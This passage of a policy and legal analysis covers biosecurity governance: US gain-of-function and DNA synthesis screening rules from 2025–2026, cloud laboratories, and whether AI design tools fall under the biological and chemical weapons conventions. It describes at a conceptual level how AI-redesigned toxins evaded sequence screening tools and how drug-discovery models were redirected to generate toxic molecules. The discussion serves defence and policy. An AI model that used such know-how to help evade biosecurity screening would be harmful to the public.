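On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order required officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the instructions the agency issued that May and June. In 2025 the suspension stopped 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

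The replacement appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. ASPR's official page, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, confirms that it replaces the 2024 policy. The new rules bar federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, defined as research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes in the table and "could result in significant negative societal consequences" (United States Government, 2026). The first outcome, making an agent's consequences more harmful, expressly includes creating mirror-image organisms.

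Research that might produce one of these outcomes, but is not expected to, can still receive funding. The scientist and a committee at their institution must assess the risks and benefits and write a safety plan. A single independent federal body then has about 90 days to recommend whether the project can go ahead without producing such an outcome. It may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work falls outside the rules.

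The largest change is in which microbes are covered. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the potential consequences of research. This closes the gap that left H7N9 outside the EU's export rules in 2013, but it makes it much less certain which research is covered.

A laboratory might grow tuberculosis bacteria with a new antibiotic to find out how resistance develops. If the experiment succeeds, it may produce resistant bacteria, one of the seven outcomes. Whether the government may fund the work depends on how likely that outcome is and whether it could have significant negative consequences for society. One reviewer might stress that tuberculosis spreads slowly and that other drugs can treat it, while another might point out that drug-resistant tuberculosis already kills many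 people.

The scientist must make this judgement before applying and put it in writing. An institution can lose its current funding and up to five years of eligibility for more over a failure to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result. A cautious scientist may choose another subject. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of risky pathogen research, told the publication carried by Huxiu that the policy could be either too lax or too strict. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall thought it was meant to discourage infectious disease research generally.

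Supporters can answer that a precise list would be easy to work around, as Western governments argued against listing agents under the BWC. A funding agency also has more freedom than a criminal court, because refusing a grant does not send anyone to prison. But scientists need more certainty than weapons inspectors, because most scientists are trying to comply. Examples of permitted and prohibited experiments would help, and agencies could publish them in the guidance they still have to write.

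Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue that guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until they have issued it and the new review process exists. As of early December 2026, the United States has formally replaced its old policy but is still building the system for approving borderline research under the new one.

Under the new policy, the United States Government also exempts purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The exemption applies even though the definition of "life sciences research" reproduced on the University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* page includes bioinformatics. A team may therefore use federal money to design a dangerous virus on a computer, but the rules apply if it proposes to make one. For computational work, the White House will set up a group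 to monitor developments in AI and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

This is almost the reverse of export control, which can cover a design but doesn't restrict a domestic experiment. The policy also covers only part of American research. Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must report privately funded work of this kind, but a company without such funding is only encouraged to adopt similar safeguards. According to the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require legislation.

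### Experiments by remote control

A cloud laboratory runs experiments for clients who send instructions over the internet and may never visit the building. Automated machines do much of the work. Cloud laboratories give small companies and universities access to equipment they could not afford, but they also make some export controls much easier to avoid, even by accident.

Suppose a company hires a foreign cloud laboratory to grow a listed bacterium in a 50-litre fermenter and test a possible vaccine ingredient. If the company imported the bacterium and the fermenter, the supplier would need a licence for each under the Australia Group's rules. But the laboratory keeps both, destroys the bacteria afterwards and sends the company a file of results, so no controlled microbe or equipment crosses a border.

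The information sent in each direction could still need a licence. The client's instructions may count as technology if they contain specific, unpublished information about producing the bacterium. The results may count for the same reason, but a table showing that a vaccine ingredient failed probably would not. An official would have to read the files to know whether they need a licence. The laboratory's staff may understand the client's project less well than the client.

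The definition of technology also doesn't cover the service the client is buying. It covers the information somebody needs to operate a fermenter, but the laboratory uses its skills on the client's behalf without teaching them. Its work might count as technical assistance if staff advise on the experiment, but that is harder to argue if they only load materials and let the machines follow the client's instructions.

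The BWC still bans holding the bacterium without a peaceful justification, wherever the person giving the instructions is. If the laboratory learns that a foreign client is working on a weapon, the catch-all may also require it to get a licence before sending the results. Both safeguards depend heavily on what the laboratory knows about the client, so checking customers and their proposed experiments would help more than adding another machine to a control list.

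In work for SIPRI in 2025, Brockmann urged the Australia Group to explain the limits of list-based controls on technology transfers and to put more emphasis on controls that do not depend on lists. The Australia Group says participants at its June 2026 plenary discussed case studies of dual-use research and the enforcement of controls on intangible transfers, but the chair's statement announced no specific new rule for either.

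### When to publish a dangerous result

There is a strong case for publishing even alarming research openly. The experts at the WHO's 2012 meeting thought the H5N1 findings could help health officials recognise dangerous strains early and might help with vaccines. Those benefits depend on many people seeing the results, including scientists in countries where the virus is spreading. Other teams also need the methods to check the findings. Secrecy may not delay others for long either, since Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams had reached similar results separately.

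One argument for restricting publication is that nobody can withdraw a method once it is published. If a result would help even a few people cause a pandemic, the harm could far exceed the ordinary benefits of a scientific paper. Licensing fermenters and microbes also achieves less if anyone can read how to make the agent without them. Delaying publication can be worthwhile even when others will eventually make the same discovery, because it gives health services time to prepare.

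A compromise would be to publish the conclusions and give the full methods only to people with a legitimate need. The American board first recommended removing the sensitive details, and the WHO meeting considered selective access. But the experts judged that removing details was not workable, and that a system for deciding who should see them would need more time and wider consultation. Those are good reasons not to improvise such a system during a dispute, but weaker reasons not to prepare one before the next dispute.

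Decisions about research are usually better made before an experiment, when reviewers can still change or stop the work and there are no results to keep secret. The CIDRAP report on the 2026 American policy quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather invest in safe facilities and training than risk prohibiting research that could prevent or treat disease. His argument is strongest for accidents, because better ventilation and training can keep a virus inside a laboratory but can't stop someone who reads the paper from making the virus elsewhere.

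Early review also cannot anticipate every result, so scientists need somewhere to take unexpected ones. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent commission that scientists could consult at any stage of a project, including on political and security questions outside their expertise. In October 2014 the Dutch government rejected the proposal because it believed its export control and biosecurity offices already had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that both offices were part of the government and that dual-use research involved more than exports. The H5N1 case supports his objection, since the export office became involved only after Fouchier had made the virus and described it at a conference.

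## Genetic sequences and what they do

A rule about dangerous biology has to apply to something an official can identify. That thing may be a named organism, such as the Ebola virus. It may be a sequence, which is the order of the chemical letters in a piece of DNA or RNA. Or it may be a function, meaning what an organism or molecule does, such as poisoning cells or making a vaccine useless.

Rules about organisms covered most of the problem when the only way to get a dangerous microbe was to find it in nature or take it from another laboratory. Companies now make DNA to order, so someone can obtain the genes for a poison without ever having the plant or microbe that makes it.

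| Case | Controlled by organism? | Controlled by sequence? | Controlled by function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A live culture of Ebola virus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A DNA strand that encodes ricin | No | Yes | Yes |
| A harmless gene found only in anthrax bacteria | No | Yes, if the rule looks at nothing else | No |
| A deadly new virus unlike any known one | Not until somebody lists it | No | Yes, if anyone knows what it does |
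| An altered toxin that still works but looks unfamiliar | No | Perhaps not | Yes |

Function gives the best answers in the table, but it is also by far the hardest of the three to check.

### Lists of names

The Australia Group's pathogen list of March 2026 begins by naming the pathogens it controls. It covers isolated live cultures of these pathogens, including dried or dormant cultures, and any material deliberately contaminated with them. It therefore does not cover soil from a field where cattle died of anthrax, even if the soil still contains spores.

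The United States also has a domestic list, the select agents. Unlike export controls, the select agent rules apply to what a laboratory stores on its own premises. Everyone with access to the agents needs clearance from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), and violations can bring up to ten years in prison, according to *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010). The National Research Council, then the research arm of the US National Academies, produced the study after a government advisory board suggested it.

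The council's committee thought a list of names was a reasonable basis for these rules. A tube of a named agent can be tracked from a registered sender to a registered recipient, so investigators can find out who had it. The drawback is that a new agent is outside the rules until officials add it to the list. In deciding what to list, officials consider biology but also economic damage, public perception and whether treatments exist, so nobody could work out from a microbe's genes alone whether it is a select agent.

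A microbe's name can also be too broad, so participants in the Australia Group have qualified some names on its list with a test of what the microbe does. The list includes the bacterium *Clostridium baratii* only in strains that produce botulinum neurotoxin, and bird flu viruses only if they are highly pathogenic.

DNA synthesis raises two further questions that a list of names leaves open, which the National Research Council called content and distance. Content is how much of an agent must be present before it counts as the agent and not a fragment. Distance is how far a sequence can differ from the known one and still go by the same name.

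### How the export list came to cover genes

The Australia Group partly addresses this problem by listing more than microbes. Its controls apply whether an agent is "natural, enhanced, modified and/or de novo synthesized", so a virus built from scratch in a laboratory needs the same licence as one taken from a patient.

The list also covers genetic elements, including genomes, chromosomes and plasmids (small loops of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes), even if they were made chemically. Any genetically modified organism that contains the listed genes needs a licence too. The exact test for whether a gene is covered depends on where it comes from.

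| Source of the gene | When a licence is needed |
|---|---|
| Listed virus | The gene, or the protein it encodes, is specific to that virus |
| Listed bacterium or fungus | The gene is specific to that microbe, and is either a significant hazard itself or "could endow or enhance pathogenicity" |
| Listed toxin | The gene encodes the toxin or one of its sub-units |

A company that wants to send an Ebola gene abroad needs a licence, whether or not the gene could hurt anyone on its own. It probably doesn't need one for a gene that anthrax bacteria use to digest sugar, even if no other species has that gene, because the gene is neither hazardous nor useful for making another microbe more harmful. It does need a licence for DNA that encodes ricin, even though no castor plant is involved.

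The rules sensibly treat viral and bacterial genes differently. Ebola virus has seven genes and needs nearly all of them to cause disease. An anthrax bacterium has more than 5,000, and most of them have the same routine functions as the genes of its harmless relatives.

The wording for bacteria is in effect a test of what a sequence does. A sequence enhances pathogenicity if inserting it would probably make an organism more effective for deliberately causing disease or death. The list's examples are close to the outcomes that the American research policy of July 2026 restricts, so an exporter may face much the same difficult judgement as a scientist applying for a grant.

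Participants have revised the clause several times, and in March 2022 they clarified the controls on genetic elements (Federal Register, 2023). An older version of the list covered only "any gene or genes specific to any listed virus", without mentioning the proteins those genes encode. Adding the proteins matters because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. Under the older wording, an exporter could have argued that a rewritten gene was no longer the virus's gene.

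The contents of a killed virus sample still count as a genetic element if a laboratory prepared the sample so that others can extract its genetic material, for example for a diagnostic test.

The controls on genetic elements apply to molecules, so a text file containing a sequence would need a licence only if it counted as controlled technology. Information in the public domain is exempt, and many pathogen sequences have been in the public database GenBank for years. A scientist may therefore need a licence to send a colleague a tube of DNA, even if the colleague could download its full sequence without one.

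### How a supplier screens an order

A licence requirement does not help if the supplier does not know what it is selling. DNA companies receive long strings of letters, often with no explanation, so they screen orders by checking both the sequence and the customer.

Screening software compares the ordered DNA sequence with a database of sequences of concern, mainly from listed pathogens and toxins. Under the 2024 American framework, an order was of concern if its closest match was a regulated agent, unless the same sequence also occurred in an unregulated organism. This exception kept the anthrax bacterium's more ordinary genes from constantly triggering alerts. The software also compared the protein that the DNA would encode, so a different DNA sequence that encoded the same protein could still match.

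Vaccine laboratories routinely order virus genes, so a match does not mean that the customer has done anything wrong. The supplier then has to find out who the customer is, whether the institution exists and what the DNA is for. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the US health department, describes the worry as people "without a legitimate and peaceful purpose" obtaining risky sequences. A company's sales staff, rather than a government, thus apply something like the general purpose criterion when they check a customer.

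### Which screening rules are binding

Nucleic acid screening was voluntary for most of its history. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts that the US government issued guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, and that companies wrote their own standards in between. The Biden administration then made screening a condition of federal research funding. In a May 2025 order on biological research, President Trump told officials to revise or replace those rules within months.

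The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. People who receive federal life-science money will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what a supplier must do to qualify:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (genetic letters) with a verified screening tool
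- verify its customers and report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

A benchtop synthesis machine must block any job that a verified tool has not authorised, except for limited offline use under approved conditions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the tools and maintain the list of sequences of concern. The health department, working with the agriculture department, will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The requirements take effect in stages until October 2027.

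An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, as under the July research policy. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. But a privately funded company or an individual may still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. Not screening also saves the supplier money, so the policy leaves competitors that do screen at a disadvantage. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could lead to rules for the whole market, and NTI wants legislators to merge the bills early in the next Congress.

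Biologists who welcome the policy see other gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which draws on coverage in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries that someone could split an order across several suppliers, none of which would see all of it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories. People can also alter a microbe's DNA without synthesising much of it. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much so quickly.

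Esvelt's objection is the most serious, because better software at each supplier would not answer it. Suppliers would have to share information about orders that look harmless on their own, and they have commercial reasons not to.

| Place | Rule | Who has to comply in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Screening policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, as each requirement takes effect |
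| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody; it is voluntary |
| European Union | Screening rules in the proposed Biotech Act | Nobody until the Parliament and Council adopt them |
| All three | Export controls on listed genetic elements | Anyone exporting them |

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* lists the British screening guidance, dated 8 October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding screening duties in December 2025. A supplier in London or Paris must by law get an export licence for a listed virus gene, but neither the British guidance nor the EU rules, which are only proposed, require it to check what a domestic customer is ordering.

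Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening around the world without a treaty, because suppliers want access to the American market. This seems plausible for large companies that want to sell to American universities, since they would probably screen all orders the same way. The rules would not affect suppliers with no American customers.

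### What happened when AI redesigned the proteins

Software that looks for resemblance to known sequences may miss a protein of concern if somebody can change its sequence a great deal without changing what it does. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers published a test of this in *Science* (Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*). They used openly available AI software to create altered versions of proteins of concern, then checked whether the tools that DNA suppliers use would recognise them. The whole test took place on computers, and four commercial DNA synthesis companies took part, according to *The Paraphrase Project* by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and the study's senior author.

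Jacob Beal, who co-wrote the study, works on a screening tool at RTX BBN Technologies. He gave the tool 10,000 altered versions of one toxin, and it caught almost none of them, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Before publishing, the team worked with the tools' makers to update them. In a second trial, the tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site. This figure can't be compared with Beal's near-zero detection rate to measure the improvement, because his is for one tool and one toxin, while the later one covers several tools and only the altered proteins that seemed most likely to work like the originals.

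Restricting the figure to proteins that would probably still work was reasonable, since screening does not need to catch an altered toxin that is no longer toxic. But Wittmann and colleagues identified those proteins by computer prediction and did not make them to check. Some of the 3 per cent that got through may therefore be harmless, and some of the versions the team set aside as unlikely to work might be dangerous.

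A miss rate of 3 per cent would let through 300 out of 10,000 working designs. An attacker would not know in advance which designs worked, though, and would still have to produce the protein and deliver it to a victim. Screening that fails occasionally can still slow an attack and make it more likely to be noticed, particularly if the supplier also checks the customer.

A follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026), tested whether the updated tools could recognise altered proteins from small pieces of their genes. It reports that two of four tools reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and that upgrades improved the other two. The new American policy requires screening at that length, so the requirement looks technically achievable. The study still calls developing other approaches to screening urgent.

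Even with the updates, a harmful protein with no known relative would have nothing in the database to match. Every altered protein in the 2025 study began as a known one. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre described predicting future synthetic proteins of concern as a significant challenge still to come.

### The case for controlling function

The simplest argument for regulating function is that people fear what a sequence does. The sequence of ricin matters only because ricin kills. The dangerous part of a weapon can also come from an organism that nobody would put on a control list. The National Research Council gave the examples of a plant toxin and a human immune-system gene, which could cause severe illness if a microbe carried it.

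Synthetic cells are artificial systems that range from mixtures of molecules that cannot reproduce to cell-like things with their own genomes. In *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, Tucholski (2026) argues that they also expose the limits of oversight based on organisms and sequences, and that officials should consider a system's properties, its intended use and where someone plans to release or use it. There may be no useful way to classify a cell assembled from parts of several species as one organism, but a reviewer can still assess whether it reproduces or survives outdoors.

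American officials had planned to move screening partway in this direction. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that, under the 2024 framework, suppliers were to start screening on 13 October 2026 for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, including those from unregulated organisms. The framework was already under revision by that date, and the new policy replaced it three weeks later. NIST now decides which sequences are of concern, so it could take the same approach.

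That plan relied on what was already known about gene function. If experiments have shown that a gene helps a microbe evade the immune system, a supplier can add its sequence to a database and look for matches. This is a better list because it catches a harmful gene from an obscure microbe, but it is still a list and cannot detect a harmful function that nobody has observed.

### Whether anyone can read function from a sequence

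To catch an unfamiliar danger, software would have to predict what a sequence does. The 2010 report concluded that this was impossible with the certainty regulation needs, and would remain so for the foreseeable future. It sharply distinguished predicting a sequence's function from classification, which assigns a sequence to a known family and was already routine.

Prediction gets harder as more parts interact. The committee considered a single protein the easiest case, followed by a group of proteins that work together, and then a whole organism in controlled conditions. The hardest case is an organism interacting with another in the natural world, where disease and transmission happen. Whether a virus spreads between people depends on the virus, their immune systems and the environment, so the virus's genes determine only part of the outcome. The National Research Council wrote that, for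 the foreseeable future, the only reliable guide to an agent's danger would be "actual experience with that agent". It thought reliable prediction might be decades or more than a century away.

The committee also judged an entirely new synthetic bioweapon implausible, because someone who cannot predict what a genome will do cannot write a new one and expect it to work. At the time, scientists had had only a few modest successes in designing single proteins.

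That part of the report is now badly out of date. Free software can redesign proteins by the thousand, and the 2025 study used predictions to pick out those likely to work. In September 2025 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI to write complete, though simple, genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. They based the designs on a well-studied natural phage and tested about 300, of which 16 worked.

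Those results also support much of what the committee said. Most of the phage genomes failed, and the researchers learned which ones worked by growing them. Predicting how a phage will behave in a dish of bacteria is also far simpler than predicting how a virus will spread through a human population. Prediction has become useful, though not certain, for single proteins. But neither the protein study nor the phage work overturns the report's conclusion about the properties that make a germ a weapon, such as how it spreads and how ill it makes people.

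How accurate a prediction must be depends on what officials do with it. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders, ten of them dangerous, and its software judges any order correctly 99 per cent of the time. It will probably flag all ten, along with about 1,000 harmless ones. Since about 99 per cent of the flags would be wrong, no court should convict anyone on a flag alone. But the supplier could reasonably ask all the flagged customers what their orders are for, if it can afford the staff.

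The committee's conclusion was mainly about the select agent rules, under which a mistake can lead to prison. For less certain cases, it described a "yellow flag" system. Scientists would use a central database to record evidence about what each sequence does, and reviewers would flag the worrying ones. A flag would prompt advice and closer attention without making anything illegal. The committee suggested considering this system but did not recommend it, because it had not studied the costs. AI predictions could be used in such a system today, provided reviewers treated them as weaker evidence than experiments.

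The strongest reason for caution, which the committee also identified, is that software that can accurately predict which sequences are dangerous can also help somebody design them. A designer can keep changing a sequence until the software predicts the desired effect. A database of known sequences carries less of this risk, since most of its contents are already public. A good predictor would protect people only if DNA suppliers around the world had access to it, but each additional copy would make a leak more likely. A few trusted organisations could partly reduce these risks by running the predictor on their own computers and telling suppliers only whether to investigate an order. They would also have to limit repeated queries, or a dishonest supplier could use the answers to improve a design.

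## Whether an AI model falls under the two conventions

Neither convention's definition of a weapon mentions software. In 2016 BWC members agreed that Article I applies to all scientific and technological developments. A government therefore cannot justify a banned germ by saying that an AI model designed it, but this does not mean that Article I bans the model itself.

The members of the two conventions have not agreed on how the definitions apply to an AI model, so whether a model is covered depends mainly on the treaties' wording. Legal and policy writers have begun to work on the subject. *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025) has chapters on AI and chemical weapons, by Marc-Michael Blum, and on AI and biological weapons, by Filippa Lentzos.

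### Agents, chemicals and equipment

Article I(1) of the BWC covers microbes, other biological agents and toxins. Article II of the CWC covers chemicals that do harm through their "chemical action on life processes". An AI model is a file of numbers, which cannot infect or poison anyone, so it falls outside both definitions whatever its purpose. It isn't a precursor either, because the CWC defines a precursor as a "chemical reactant".

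The 1996 understanding that Article I covers the components of agents could arguably extend to a viral genome sequence written by a model, as a component of the virus. This argument is much stronger once a DNA company has turned the sequence into a molecule, because Article I bans agents by type and quantity, and quantity means little for a text file that anyone can copy a million times.

Equipment is a more promising category. The BWC covers equipment that someone designed for using agents or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The CWC covers equipment "specifically designed for use directly in connection with" the employment of chemical munitions and devices. Under both, coverage depends on what the equipment was designed to do.

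| Software | Is it prohibited equipment? |
|---|---|
| A model that designs proteins or toxic molecules | No; it helps to create an agent or chemical but does not use one |
| A model that plans how to make a chemical | No, for the same reason |
| A program written to control a drone that sprays nerve agent or anthrax | Probably, if software can be equipment |
| A weather model that an army borrows to predict where gas will drift | No; its developers designed it to forecast the weather |

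Whether software can be equipment is debatable. Export control lists treat equipment, software and technology as separate categories, which suggests that officials normally use "equipment" for physical things. But the law of treaties requires interpreters to consider a treaty's purpose, and the BWC's preamble gives its aim as excluding "completely" the possibility of biological weapons, which supports a broader reading. A program installed in a sprayer is also, in practice, part of the sprayer. The answer matters little for the models that worry people most, because they help to design or make agents and would fail the rest of the test anyway.

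The CWC also requires members to declare and destroy chemical weapons production facilities, which include equipment for the final stage of making certain chemicals and for filling weapons. The computer that runs a nerve agent reactor could be part of such a facility, but an AI model used earlier to propose the molecule could not.

### Development and assistance

Both treaties forbid members to "develop" the weapons, and neither defines the word. The CWC defines the production of a chemical as its formation through chemical reaction. "Develop" is a separate item in the list of forbidden acts, so it should cover something that can happen before any reaction takes place, most obviously choosing which molecule to make. On this reading, a weapons team that uses a model to choose its next nerve agent is developing a chemical weapon, even if it has no laboratory. A drug company could lawfully use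 the same model because it is developing a medicine.

This interpretation rests on the text alone, and a government could argue that early computer work is only research. That argument has some force under the BWC, because its negotiators dropped Britain's proposal to ban research explicitly. It is weaker under the CWC, where research is a permitted purpose only if it is peaceful or serves another permitted purpose, such as protection.

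The rules on assistance differ more. Under Article I(1)(d) of the CWC, a member state may not "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids. "In any way" easily covers handing over a model, and "anyone" covers terrorists as well as governments.

Read literally, Article III of the BWC does not prohibit a government from giving a terrorist group an AI model that designs pathogens. The article bans transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", but only of agents, toxins, weapons and equipment, and a model is none of these. It also bans assistance, but only to "any State, group of States or international organizations", which does not include terrorist groups.

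Few governments would want to defend that reading in public. BWC members have declared that Article III covers recipients at every level, including those below the state. Resolution 1540 also forbids states from giving any form of support, which would include providing a model, to non-state groups that try to obtain the weapons.

Neither convention specifies what a helper has to know. Under the general law of state responsibility, as the UN's International Law Commission set it out in 2001, a state that helps another state break the law is responsible only if it knows the circumstances. A government that supplies a model to a foreign university would therefore probably not be in breach if it didn't know that the army runs the laboratory, but it probably would be if its intelligence service had warned it.

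### What governments must criminalise

The conventions bind states, so a private person or company can breach only the national laws that carry them out. Article VII of the CWC requires each state to make it a crime for people and companies to do anything the treaty forbids a state to do. Since a state may not assist a chemical weapons programme, its law has to punish private assistance too.

Article IV of the BWC requires states parties to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the development, production and possession of biological weapons. It does not mention assistance or explicitly require criminal penalties. Resolution 1540 fills much of this gap by requiring every state to have effective laws against non-state groups that develop, acquire or use these weapons, and against anyone who assists or finances them.

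None of these provisions expressly requires a government to criminalize training, owning or publishing a capable model, though a legislature may choose to do so.

### Four cases

| Case | Does a state breach a treaty? | Who might face national law? |
|---|---|---|
| A state trains a model for a weapons programme | Yes, the state that trains it | The people involved, if a country is willing to prosecute them |
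| A company publishes a biological design tool | No | The company, if it knowingly helps a weapons maker or breaks an export rule |
| Researchers generate predicted toxic molecules and make none | No | Probably nobody, unless a rule on sharing the results applies |
| A chatbot helps a stranger who intends harm | Not through the conversation alone | The stranger, and the company if it knew enough |

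If "develop" covers design work, a state violates the CWC when its defence ministry trains a model to find new nerve agents for its artillery, even if no one has made the agents yet. The state likewise violates the BWC if the ministry trains a model to design pathogens for use against an enemy, though the BWC may not cover research.

The model is evidence of the violation but is not itself the banned object. If a new government ends the chemical programme, it must destroy the chemicals, munitions and production facilities, but no article explicitly obliges it to delete the model's weights. It could keep them on a server or give them to a civilian agency that tests medicines for side effects. Notebooks and experienced chemists from older programmes pose a similar problem, but weights are much easier to copy than a chemist's experience.

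Proving what the ministry was doing would also be hard, because a laboratory that develops antidotes needs to know which unfamiliar chemicals are dangerous and might train an almost identical model to find out. The quantity of a real nerve agent is a clue to its purpose, because no defence laboratory needs ten tonnes of it. For a model, investigators would have to look at who ordered it, what its developers trained it to look for, and who received the results. If the developers scored molecules on how well they would suit an artillery shell and sent the best ones to a munitions factory, the ministry could not plausibly claim to be working on antidotes.

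By contrast, a company that publishes a biological design tool for vaccine research isn't a party to the BWC and hasn't set out to help anyone make a weapon. Its home state isn't normally responsible for the publication either, because a private company's acts count as the state's only in limited circumstances, such as when the state directs or controls them.

Article IV requires a state to "prevent" the development of biological weapons on its territory or under its jurisdiction or control. That duty doesn't easily extend to what a stranger in another country does with a downloaded model, so it would be hard to argue that the home state has failed in it.

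If the company adapts the tool for a customer it knows is working on a weapon, it becomes an accomplice, and a national law that follows Resolution 1540 should punish it. If the customer is a foreign state and the company's government knowingly arranges the sale, that government violates Article III. Open publication is harder to control because the company has no particular customer to investigate, and export rules are looser for published information.

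A government that blocks publication may face a complaint under Article X of the BWC, in which members promise to share equipment and information for peaceful purposes. Shearer, Vahey and colleagues point out that, without a protocol, each member decides for itself what Article X requires. If a government insists that a model is "equipment" under Article I, other states could more easily claim access to it under Article X.

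The third case has happened. In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, which warned about what drug discovery software could do. According to the summary in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they adjusted a commercial model so that it generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some of them related to known chemical warfare agents.

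A predicted molecule is not a toxic chemical under the CWC, because no substance exists that could act on anyone's body. Some of the molecules might belong to families on the Schedules, which include chemicals that nobody has made. But the duties to declare apply to actual chemicals and the plants that handle them, so a company does not have to declare a list on a computer. The researchers also had a peaceful purpose, whereas a weapons ministry that generated the same list to choose an agent would probably be developing a weapon.

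The study shows that someone can easily redirect a useful tool, but it does not show that most of the molecules would work as weapons. The predictions could be wrong, and a weapons maker would still have to produce the chemical. The OPCW working group behind the 2026 report says this has been difficult in the past partly because it requires practical experience, ingredients and specialised equipment. It believes that AI tools can now reduce the time and technical knowledge needed to plan a synthesis, though a weapons maker would still have to obtain the ingredients.

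In the last case, a man who wants to poison a crowd gets help from a chatbot. If he then acquires a toxic chemical for the attack, he has a chemical weapon, and a CWC member must have a law that lets it prosecute him. If he has only asked questions, prosecutors may need to rely on national laws about attempts, conspiracy or preparation.

A chatbot is not a legal person and cannot commit a crime. The company that runs it usually lacks the knowledge that criminal law requires of an accomplice. In the United States, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p) makes it a crime to give someone information about making a weapon of mass destruction, knowing that the recipient intends to use it for a federal crime of violence. If no employee saw the conversation, prosecutors would have trouble proving that the company knew. Their case would be much stronger if employees had read the conversation, understood the plan and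 left the account open.

The company's home state violates the CWC if it never passed the laws that Article VII requires, but not merely because this happened. If the man was working for a foreign government's weapons programme, that government is responsible for what he did on its behalf.

### The OPCW's report on AI

The OPCW report of March 2026 came from a temporary working group of the organisation's Scientific Advisory Board. Its fifteen members, from fourteen countries, worked through 2025 and made sixteen recommendations. They concluded that governing the misuse of AI is outside the OPCW's mandate. But they wanted the organisation to take an active role, for example by contributing to certification standards meant to prevent misuse in chemistry.

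This conclusion is not a legal ruling that AI is outside the CWC. Hotchkiss and Mousannif's slides about the report, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, describe the analysis as purely scientific and technical, with political questions left to the Director-General and the members.

The OPCW could also inspect a computing centre through a challenge inspection, which a member can request at any location in another member state if it suspects a violation. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. The treaty also lets the inspected state protect sensitive information by covering its computers and logging them off, so inspectors might learn very little about a model.

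The working group was especially concerned about chemicals outside the Schedules. It warned that thousands of possible relatives of known chemical warfare agents may be about as lethal but not subject to current controls. AI planning tools might also find ways to make a known agent from unlisted precursors. The general purpose criterion bans all of these chemicals as weapons, but routine inspections would be less likely to find them, and customs officers would have no list entry to check.

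The OPCW experts recommended that the organisation explore using the same kinds of tools itself to find these blind spots. This would be lawful because its purpose is protection, and it could help laboratories recognise a new agent sooner. But the OPCW would in effect be repeating the 2022 molecule study and adding ways to make the molecules, and the results would be extremely useful to anyone who stole them. Governments kept the Novichok agents off the Schedules partly because they worried about drawing attention to them, and the same worry applies here. The OPCW's confidentiality rules would cover the results, but the organisation should decide how to store them before it produces any.

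The recommendation on vendors is more modest. The OPCW would keep a current list of suppliers of AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to tools that the public can use without an identity check. Staff would contact the suppliers, explain the risks under the CWC and encourage safeguards such as verifying users, blocking attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and testing models for dangerous abilities before release.

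This is worth doing, because a small software company may never have heard of the CWC. But the OPCW cannot compel a supplier to act, and some of the tools are open-source programs that people run on their own computers. Even if the developer agrees to add a filter to the next version, the copies already in use will not have it. The list also needs to be handled carefully, because if it became public, a would-be poisoner could use it to find suppliers that don't question their customers.

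The working group also recommended a list of signs that someone may be misusing AI, for use by national authorities. Its suggestions were:

- acquiring or making scheduled, toxic or novel related chemicals without a legitimate reason
- unusual patterns of queries on synthesis platforms
- anonymous access for sensitive queries
- rapid prototyping of new precursors or intermediates

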